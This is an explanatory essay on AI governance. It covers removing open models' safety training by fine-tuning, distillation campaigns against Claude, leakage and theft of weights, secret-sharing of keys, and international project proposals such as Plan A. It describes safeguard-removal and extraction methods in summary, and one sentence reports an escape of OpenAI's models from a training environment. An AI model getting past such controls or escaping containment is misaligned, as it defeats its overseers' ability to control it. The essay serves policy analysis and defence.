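A model's refusals mostly come from late training, which leaves its underlying knowledge largely intact. A little more training can remove the refusals. In the best-known early result, from 2023, researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of compute, according to Toh and Jain (2026) in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones.

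Llama 2 is long out of date, and researchers have since proposed dozens of defences, but these have mostly failed. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, five of which had special protection against tampering. They tried 40 combinations of settings for each attack and counted only those that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by at most a tenth. They then graded the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. After the most effective attack, every model scored above 0.74. This doesn't prove that the instructions would have worked, since a convincing answer can still be wrong.

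Developers have tended to overestimate their defences against hostile fine-tuning. They often report that a model withstands thousands of steps, but Hossain and colleagues note that the best defences of the same kinds withstand only several hundred when outsiders attack them.

Removing dangerous material before training works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data after filtering out text related to biological threats. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the training compute and did not visibly harm the models' other abilities. The models remained substantially resistant when the researchers then tried to teach them the missing subject, using 300 million tokens over 10,000 steps. Earlier methods had failed after a few dozen steps.

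That is a large improvement, but an attacker could still easily afford the computing time. By the rule of thumb for training, fine-tuning on 300 million tokens would take about nine chip-hours for a model of this size and about 1,250 for the trillion-parameter model. Collecting that much suitable text might be harder. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt.

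A government that publishes weights should therefore assume that someone will remove the refusals, and judge the model by what it can do without them. Closed models have a similar weakness if customers can fine-tune them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment that compromised GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service with ten examples, for less than $0.20. But a company that hosts its model can detect such misuse and close the customer's account.

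### What customers can learn from the answers

The simplest way to let a partner benefit from a model is to sell the partner the same access other customers get. The host keeps the weights and can monitor use, limit it or update the safeguards. But it can't stop customers from saving the model's answers and using them to train another model, which is called distillation.

Distillers want a model's reasoning and grading as well as its final answers. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how DeepSeek asked Anthropic's model Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which produced examples for training a reasoning model. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, using it as a reward model for reinforcement learning. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek,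 Moonshot AI and MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The campaigns seem to have grown since that February report. In June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). In September the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distillation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They also said that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If so, distillation can be very fast. Fable 5 came out on 9 June and was offline for almost three weeks after that, yet Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July.

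Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models. The NSA, CISA and FBI call it the "critical core" of the companies' development, but some of their details are inconsistent. They write that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. One of those models is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025, months after R1 and V3 first appeared. Perhaps the agencies meant later versions of V3.

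The dataset is also small by the standards of early training. At 2,000 tokens each, the 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the text DeepSeek used for its V4 model. But late training needs far less text, and a good example of reasoning is much more useful there than an ordinary web page.

In a test by Anthropic, a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8 per cent, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026). Hiding the full reasoning therefore makes distillation less effective, but the reported figures don't include the model's score before any distillation, so we can't tell from them how much training on the summaries improved it.

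Companies can make distillation harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new measures cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. With some models, new accounts can no longer edit the record of a conversation, which distillers had done to draw out hidden reasoning. A classifier blocks other attempts, and accounts that keep trying face tighter limits and have to pay for blocked requests. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning distillers away. However, its figures cover only the extraction it can detect, and distillers can move to a competitor with weaker defences.

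Some defences also make an interface less useful to an honest partner. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it said that its safeguards against using the model to develop competing models would make Fable 5 less effective without any notice to the user (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. But that share might include a foreign safety institute studying how models are trained, which would then be testing a weakened model without knowing it.

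### Deeper access for testers

Structured access can give testers more, such as a version of the model without some of its safeguards, a view of its activations, or permission to fine-tune it on the host's servers. The host knows who the testers are and can record what they do. Toh and Jain propose giving auditors this kind of access to every model above a basic level of capability.

Every extra number the host returns can reveal something about the weights. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reconstructed the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, using the probabilities that the interface gave for possible next tokens. The models were old, the layer was a small part of them, and OpenAI changed the interface afterwards. The danger is greater when testers can see activations from every layer.

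Testers can also distil the model, and with the safeguards off they might collect dangerous answers that ordinary customers never see. Limiting the number of answers gives some protection, since an evaluation might need 50,000 answers, whereas MiniMax's distillation campaign involved more than 13 million exchanges. But DeepSeek's involved just over 150,000, so a host can't tell a thorough test from a small, well-targeted theft by volume alone.

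### A guarded building and its outgoing-data cap

A partner may want a copy of the model in its own country so that a foreign government can't suddenly cut off access. The owner could install one in a guarded facility there and have the owner's staff watch the machines, but this exposes the weights to whoever controls the site. Suppose five countries each host a copy, and each copy has an independent 2 per cent chance of being stolen in a given year. The chance that at least one is stolen that year is then 9.6 per cent (1 − 0.98⁵), compared with 2 per cent for a single site.

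An outgoing-data cap slows the theft. The least time a file needs to leave is

time = size of the file / permitted rate

| File | Size | Time at 1 megabyte per second |
|---|---|---|
| Training recipe | 50 kilobytes | 0.05 seconds |
| Compressed weights of the trillion-parameter model | 500 gigabytes | 5.8 days |
| Weights of a smaller model | 1 terabyte | 11.6 days |
| Full weights of the trillion-parameter model | 2 terabytes | 23 days |

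The defenders have to notice the theft within the time the cap allows. They should plan for the theft of a compressed copy, which stores each weight in four bits instead of sixteen and usually loses only a little performance.

The cap does not protect recipes. To hold back a 50-kilobyte recipe for 11.6 days, the facility would have to release no more than one byte every 20 seconds, which is too slow for any useful work. The cap also doesn't stop anyone from carrying out a hard drive if the guards don't search people at the door.

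A cap on outgoing data also suits some facilities better than others. One megabyte a second can carry about 250,000 tokens of text every second, which is ample for a research institute. A popular chatbot may need a hundred times as much, and at that rate a thief could copy out a terabyte in less than three hours. The chatbot's operator would also have to check the outgoing data, since the thief could disguise pieces of the weights as answers.

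### How well companies guard weights

In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, defined five security levels for weights, based on the strongest attacker each level should keep out. The attackers' budgets are rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Level | Attacker | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | $1 million |
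| 4 | A leading state's hackers on an ordinary operation | $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | $1 billion |

A frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so a state would have good reason to mount the most expensive kind of operation to steal its weights. Companies probably can't withstand such an operation alone. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites RAND's finding that stopping determined states may be impossible without government help.

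There is little public evidence of how secure the companies are. When Anthropic strengthened its security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it aimed to stop most criminals and other non-state attackers, but did not promise to stop the most sophisticated insiders or a state that specifically targeted it. That corresponds roughly to RAND's third level, without full protection from insiders. The measures included an early form of a cap on outgoing data. No leading company appears to have shown publicly that it meets either of the top two levels. The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 is discouraging because a company that can't keep its models inside a training environment may also struggle to keep spies out of it.

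A government could help raise these levels, but it would then have more control over the model, and foreign partners would depend even more on its goodwill.

### Keys held by several countries

Instead of trusting one host, several countries could store the weights in encrypted form and divide the key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. Suppose five countries each hold a share of the key, and any three must agree before the model can run. Suppose too that the key is the number 7. (A real one would have dozens of digits.) A computer picks two more numbers at random, say 3 and 2, and uses them in the formula

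f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x²

It gives the first country the value at x = 1, the second the value at x = 2, and so on:

| Country | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 12 | 21 | 34 | 51 | 72 |

Only one curve of this type passes through any three of these points, so three countries can work out its value at x = 0, which is the key. For countries 1, 2 and 3, the calculation is

key = (3 × 12) − (3 × 21) + 34 = 7

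Two countries can't recover the key, because for every possible key some curve passes through their two points. Real schemes use remainders after division by a large prime number, so that two shares reveal nothing about the key.

If each country again has a 2 per cent chance a year of losing its share, the chance that thieves get three or more in a year is about 1 in 13,000. But splitting the key protects the weights only in storage. To run the model, a computer has to rebuild the key and decrypt the weights, and anyone who controls that computer could copy both. The countries would therefore need sealed hardware like that used in confidential computing. Before sending its share, each country would check the hardware's signed record of the program running on it. Gomes recommends such hardware for protecting weights from extraction.

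Sealed hardware is weakest against someone who can open the machine. In October 2025 researchers showed that a device costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, could defeat the protection in recent Intel and AMD processors. The building would still need guards from several countries, and people could still distill the model by training another one on its answers.

The rule for using the key is also a political choice. If using the key takes three of five shares, any three countries can run the model over the objections of the other two. If the United States and three allies held four of the shares, they could run the model without China's consent, while China would need the support of two of those countries. The designers could instead require a share from each side, but then either side could stop everyone from using the model by withholding its share. Some proposed international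 projects would divide weights among their members in a similar way.

### The case for publishing weights

Publishing weights gives up all this control, but there are serious reasons to do it, including independent scrutiny. Hossain and colleagues could test 21 models for tampering only because they had the weights, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek-R1 with letting outsiders do safety research on a model near the frontier. Structured access could allow some of this work without publishing weights, but the company would choose who studies its model and could end a study it disliked.

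Openness also makes people less dependent on a few companies. A user who holds the weights doesn't have to worry that the developer will quietly weaken the model or that a government will switch it off, as happened to Fable 5's customers in June 2026.

Poorer countries have the most to gain from published weights. Gomes cites a 2024 study in which only 30 countries had public cloud data centres with the graphics chips used for AI. The United States and China together had 49 such cloud regions, and the other 28 countries had 52. Few countries can train a large model, but many could adapt a published one to their own languages and run it without sending citizens' data abroad. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

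Gomes also argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards smuggled chips and unmonitored services. The evidence for smuggling is good, but it concerns restrictions on chips, so it doesn't show what would happen if companies stopped publishing their strongest weights while smaller open models remained available.

The argument about poorer countries is also stronger for small models than for frontier ones. A ministry with ordinary servers can run a small model, but it would need sixteen H200s to run the trillion-parameter one. Toh and Jain therefore want open weights for models suited to learning and much ordinary research, and supervised access for the most capable models. This would keep most of the practical benefits for poorer countries but do less for scrutiny and the distribution of power, because the models that most need outside checks would stay closed.

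### How the gap between open and closed models changes the answer

The harm from publishing a model depends on what people can already download. Casper and colleagues put open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind closed ones, based on estimates from 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI more recently put the average lag at four months. Publishing a model adds little danger if it is no more capable than the best open one, but publishing a frontier model gives attackers its capabilities about four months sooner.

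The value of those months depends on the danger. They may help a good deal against hacking, because defenders can repair important software in that time. But if a country needs years to improve its defences against biological weapons, a short delay by one company achieves little, and it would be more useful for all the leading developers, including the Chinese ones, to agree to withhold the weights of models above a certain level of biological ability.

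The average gap may also mislead. It compares released models, but the models that found the weaknesses in cryptography were still unreleased. The gap also partly results from the decisions it is supposed to guide. When a company publishes a frontier model because it expects others to catch up soon, it helps them do so. Distillation from closed models shortens the gap further.

Nobody can reverse a release, so developers could publish in stages. Casper and colleagues want researchers to develop this approach. A company would first offer a new model through an interface and watch how people misuse it. It would publish the weights only after outside testers had removed the model's refusals and found that it added little to what was already available. Users in poorer countries would still get the weights, but some months later.

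## Where proposed international projects draw the line

A company can decide alone when to publish a model's weights, but governments that distrust each other have to agree on an international project's rules for weights, training recipes, compute and safety methods. Proposals range from regular meetings between officials to a joint monopoly on the most powerful AI.

### Sharing practice and little else

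Under the most modest proposal, which Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel", the United States and China would each make their own models safer out of self-interest, whatever the other does. They would tell each other about new threats and about ways to detect and reduce dangerous abilities. Experts could discuss the less sensitive subjects in unofficial dialogues. The plan wouldn't require either country to hand over models, chips or training recipes.

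Sheehan expects both sides to learn something. American researchers have worked on frontier safety for longer, but China has four years of experience with detailed AI regulations that require models to be registered and tested. The United States could study how this system works without copying its controls on speech. This knowledge is among the safest to exchange because it helps a government run a testing regime but does not help anyone train a model.

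MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, would limit talks between the United States and China to the risks of hacking, weapons of mass destruction, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Experts from government agencies would compare testing protocols, red-teaming methods and ways to reduce these risks. Export controls and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda. The two sides could discuss how to make open-weight models more secure, but the United States would not press China to stop publishing them.

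This would keep the talks from becoming a trade of chips for safety promises. But MacCarthy and Schonander's list includes alignment methods, which are hard to explain without revealing part of a training recipe. The experts would have to decide at each meeting how much detail to give.

The main weakness of both proposals is that neither side can check what the other tells it. Sheehan replies that a long conversation usually shows whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, which helps to predict what it will do. Such a conversation is reasonable evidence that officials understand a risk, but weaker evidence of how their side will act, because those officials can still be overruled. Sheehan accepts that the approach may not be enough.

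MacCarthy and Schonander's proposal may also be too modest in one respect. In July 2026 they thought the next talks could not achieve a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines. By September the two governments had agreed on a channel for AI incidents, though without red lines.

### What Chinese experts ask for

*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises the terms that several Chinese scholars published around the May 2026 summit. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and prefers narrow work on safety evaluation, joint or parallel exercises, shared terminology and communication about incidents. This is close to what the American authors propose.

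Cai Cuihong of Fudan University puts more weight on reciprocity, with both countries exchanging incident reports, evaluation methods, red-teaming methods and ways to detect deepfakes. China would not accept "being folded passively" into review systems that the United States designed alone. It would presumably reject an arrangement in which Americans tested Chinese models with secret questions and offered nothing similar in return. Cai's demand is compatible with the American refusal to bargain over chips, because each side would give the same kind of information it received.

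The two sides disagree more about scope. Cai warns against using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models, cloud services, scientific exchange or the movement of researchers. Six months later the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote use of chips. American authors treat such controls as a separate subject, but a Chinese negotiator may not. Cai also wants poorer countries to have a say, which they do not get in a dialogue between two governments. These scholars help shape the debate in China but do not speak for its government.

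### A project modelled on Intelsat

Intelsat was an international organisation that built and ran a global system of communications satellites. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964, and by 1969 its satellites covered every inhabited continent. Members invested money and received satellite service, a financial return, and free access to all of Intelsat's inventions and technical data, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work as well as the best humans.

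Intelsat's openness did not extend to military satellites. Armed forces built their own classified systems, and American arms-export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information about those systems. Governments could keep civil and military satellites separate, but one AI model can serve both purposes. Forethought therefore expects the United States to be less willing to share AI technology than it was to share satellite technology. It suggests giving a few founding members full technical access and everyone else limited access.

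Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the idea into a draft treaty. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to making advanced chips. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI. Members would need the project's approval to train any other model with more than 10²⁷ operations, about eight times the compute of the hypothetical trillion-parameter model.

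The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and half of the project's data centres. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. Each founder would also hold an encrypted part of the weights, and two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, would have to agree to decrypt them. Countries outside the project that stopped training frontier models would get cheap, restricted access to its models and a share of the profits. Those that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

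The draft treaty also omits Intelsat's most generous rule, which gave members a right to technical data. The project would own its inventions and models, and the listed benefits of membership include profits, influence and the right to buy advanced chips.

Forethought says openly that the plan would let the United States entrench its dominance in AI, and offers this as a reason for Americans to join. The other founders' main protection is the voting rule for major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights. The proposal's summary requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty leaves out the second condition. Companies could buy up to 23 per cent of the shares but would have no votes. If they bought the full 23 per cent and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 per cent, or 67.5 per cent of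 the votes. Under the draft treaty, that would be just enough to make major decisions alone.

The allies would then have to rely on the shutdown switches and on the divided weights, but dividing the weights protects them only while they are in storage. Six allies could also unlock the weights without American consent, which Congress might find hard to accept.

To prevent lasting American control, Forethought proposes making the first treaty temporary. Members would replace it within five years of developing AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. Intelsat's members did something similar. The American share of the vote began at 60.1 per cent, and a new agreement capped it at 40 per cent in 1973. But everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. Forethought accepts that if American dominance in AI grows instead, the United States may be less willing to give up influence later.

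China could join but would not be a founder, because the draft assumes that the United States would refuse. The draft also leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make it easier for China to join. A small group can agree quickly, and Intelsat's founders signed two years after the American law that started the process. However, China would be joining a system whose rules nine other countries had written, which Cai says it would not accept. Forethought lists racing or conflict with China as a drawback and calls its support for the project tentative.

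### A laboratory like CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a common model for joint AI research. Under its 1953 convention, CERN does no work for military requirements and must publish its results or make them generally available. An AI laboratory that adopted the publication rule unchanged would have to publish its training recipes and arguably its weights, since a trained model is a result of the research. A CERN for AI would therefore need an exception for at least the weights.

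The Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023, would be a highly secretive joint laboratory and the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. It would have high security and share the benefits among its members. Countries outside the consortium would have to accept a ban on their own work. Its designers chose not to address whether that is politically feasible, and offered the consortium as a vision of where governance could end up.

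### Plan A and its four levels of secrecy

The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040 Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It presents its recommendation as a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group released it on 9 July 2026, calling for a "verified slowdown", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

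In Plan A, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments take control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones. They move the chips to licensed data centres that each side can inspect, then jointly raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. Existing companies keep training and selling models. Some data centres do research and train new models, while others only run approved models for customers.

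The plan discusses four possible rules for what may leave the research data centres. Under all four, each government could see how the other used its compute, the public could keep using AI models, and security would be strong enough to protect weights from other states.

Under total research transparency, the authors' preferred option, almost all code, documentation and experimental results would be public. Weights, activations, some training data and some settings would stay in a store that no human could read, not even the company's own researchers. Anyone could buy computing time at the site and run experiments on partly trained models. The site could send out only about one megabyte a second. Users would bid for this capacity, and a public archive would keep a copy of everything that left.

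Astral Codex Ten writes that stealing weights over the network from Plan A's data centres would take decades. At one megabyte a second, only files of several hundred terabytes would take that long. The hypothetical trillion-parameter model could be copied in 23 days. The public archive may protect the weights better than the slow transfer speed does, because a thief would have to disguise them in files that anyone could examine.

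Under filtered transparency, researchers would work inside a secure area alongside American and Chinese auditors. The auditors would write reports about the models' abilities and safety, and both governments would approve what to release and what to black out. Model weights could go to the data centres that serve customers, and researchers could go home with whatever they remembered.

Algorithmic security would close that gap by keeping researchers and auditors on site and cutting off their communication with the outside. Only the weights would leave the site, and they would go only to the customer data centres. The two governments would have to trust the auditors almost completely, because nobody outside would know enough to supervise them.

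The last option is a halt to AI research that needs large amounts of compute. Governments could enforce it with declarations and physical inspections, without giving each other digital access to their data centres. This option resembles the agreement that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

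### How much would leak

The plan gives guesses for the share of algorithmic progress that would reach outsiders under each option. The last column shows how much a secret project's training efficiency could gain if the open projects made training ten times as efficient. It assumes the shares apply on a logarithmic scale, so a leak of 67 per cent gives a gain of 10^0.67.

| Option | What can leave the research site | Estimated leak | Secret project's gain |
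|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research, but not weights | 67% | 4.7 times |
| Filtered transparency | Approved reports, researchers, weights for customer data centres | 47% | 3 times |
| Algorithmic security | Weights for customer data centres | 14% | 1.4 times |

The estimates depend on how much progress comes from ideas that people can easily pass on, such as a change to a model's architecture, and how much comes from large datasets that would stay inside the project. As a result, even total transparency would leak only about two-thirds of the progress. Filtering the reports lowers the estimate by 20 percentage points, and confining the researchers lowers it by another 33, because the authors expect most of the leakage to come through people.

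These numbers are very rough. The authors say they are not security experts and invite people who are to make their own forecasts, including forecasts of how quickly ideas leak. That speed matters because a secret project gains much less from a method that reaches it after five years than after a week.

Other researchers are somewhat more hopeful about secrecy. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), notes that some ideas can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, but calls the problem of protecting them "not intractable". If that is right, algorithmic security may be more practical than Plan A suggests, although it would still require people to live under severe restrictions.

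### Why publish the algorithms but guard the weights

The authors recommend total transparency because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects. With total transparency, governments would get independent advice, and more researchers could work on alignment with the newest models. A company that wanted to cheat would struggle to predict what thousands of outsiders might look for in its records. A developer that trained a model to be secretly loyal to a company or a government would leave evidence that anyone could find.

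The proposed projects would still guard model weights, which are easier to contain than algorithms. Losing the weights would speed up secret projects and make misuse easier. The main safeguard for algorithms is to discover fewer dangerous ones. Regulators would steer companies towards making progress through more compute or things that are hard to copy, such as large collections of training environments. Publishing algorithms would also weaken the incentive to race for new ones.

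The authors admit two problems with the plan. Companies might avoid research that could embarrass them, such as tests for bad behaviour, because they could not hide the results. The leading companies and much of the American government would probably oppose the plan.

### Secret projects

The scenario itself shows how publishing everything could go wrong. In 2031 a Chinese company finds early signs of a way for models to keep learning while they work. Researchers around the world see the results and argue about them before the American and Chinese presidents agree to ban the technique. By then anyone running a secret project has seen the results too, and has no reason to obey the ban.

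The authors reply that a secret project would have too few chips to quickly use what it learned. They estimate that governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a country using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. In the scenario, a secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100s, compared with about 100 million for open research in early 2029. In the tenfold example, going from total transparency to algorithmic security would cut the secret project's effective compute by about 70 per cent, as much as finding 70 per cent of its chips.

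This is a good reply if better algorithms arrive gradually, but a much weaker one if someone finds a method that needs very little compute. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* describes its model of secret projects as a current best guess and lists the subject for further research.

A commenter on the plan's announcement proposed almost the opposite. Only researchers with security clearance would learn about advanced methods, sharing them would be a serious crime, and American and Chinese staff would work in each other's laboratories. Another commenter pointed out that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient method and could each use it in secret. One of the plan's authors objected that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to the idea if its drawbacks could be reduced.

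### Losing the lead and getting China to agree

Under total transparency, the United States would lose whatever part of its lead depends on better algorithms. If the agreement then collapsed, many companies in several countries would know the same methods. They would also have far more chips, a danger that the researcher Tom Davidson calls "dry tinder". The authors suggest that a version of the plan could limit compute more and algorithms less, which would reduce this danger and be easier to enforce.

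Plan A's proponents regard a smaller lead as partly an advantage, because no single company or country could then dominate the others. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* also accepts that the plan would greatly reduce AI companies' profits. The position is coherent, but it will not persuade an American president who wants to keep the lead, unless that president values time and a view into China's data centres more than the lead.

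The plan also needs China to want the agreement. Its authors expect China to agree because it is behind and would gain from a deal that keeps the two countries level. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, doubts that a rising power only about eight months behind would accept such intrusive inspections to avoid losing a race it may not expect to lose. The plan's authors reply that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want an agreement, but this only shifts the question of willingness from one country to the other. The plan works best if both governments fear an uncontrolled race more than they fear each other.

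The critique also points out that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. Each country could destroy the other's AI chips but would lose its own in return. In the 2031 example, the presidents just bargain and threaten each other. The plan's authors chose not to specify more and say they would welcome a better system, but they argue that transparency would improve on the present situation even without one. Still, a government would probably want to know how disputes would be settled before it let a rival threaten so much of its economy.

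Semafor wrote that the plan "reads a bit like a fairy tale", in which leaders put politics and self-interest aside. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the aim was careful analysis and that he hoped others would turn it into something more persuasive. The plan's detail is useful even to people who consider the whole unrealistic, because governments could adopt parts of it, such as filtered reports or resident auditors, in a smaller agreement.

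A halt would avoid the question of how to share new algorithms, but it would have to last. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says people should prefer a halt if they expect the agreement to be stable and think more capable models would not help much with safety. But it warns that even a well-run halt could collapse within about a decade into another dangerous race.

### The proposals side by side

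| Proposal | Evaluations and safety methods | Verification | Compute | Training recipes | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety in parallel | Countries exchange approaches | None | No bargaining over chips | Not offered | Not offered |
| Brookings exchange | Agencies compare tests and safeguards | None | Export controls stay outside the talks | Not offered | No talks on access to American models |
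| Intelsat-style project | Members agree on a common safety policy | Oversight of large training runs outside the project | Half in the US, half in other founding countries | The project owns them | Founders hold encrypted parts |
| Laboratory under CERN's rule | Published | Not specified | Shared | Published | Published unless members make an exception |
| Total research transparency | Public | Monitoring by both governments, with public records | Inspected sites where anyone can buy time | Mostly public | Guarded in data centres |
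| Filtered transparency | Approved reports | Auditors inside | Inspected sites | Kept inside, but researchers remember them | Guarded in data centres |
| Algorithmic security | Kept inside | Auditors who live on site | Inspected sites | Kept inside | Guarded in data centres |
| Halt | No new frontier models to test | Declarations and physical inspections | No large-scale AI research | Few new ones | No new frontier models |
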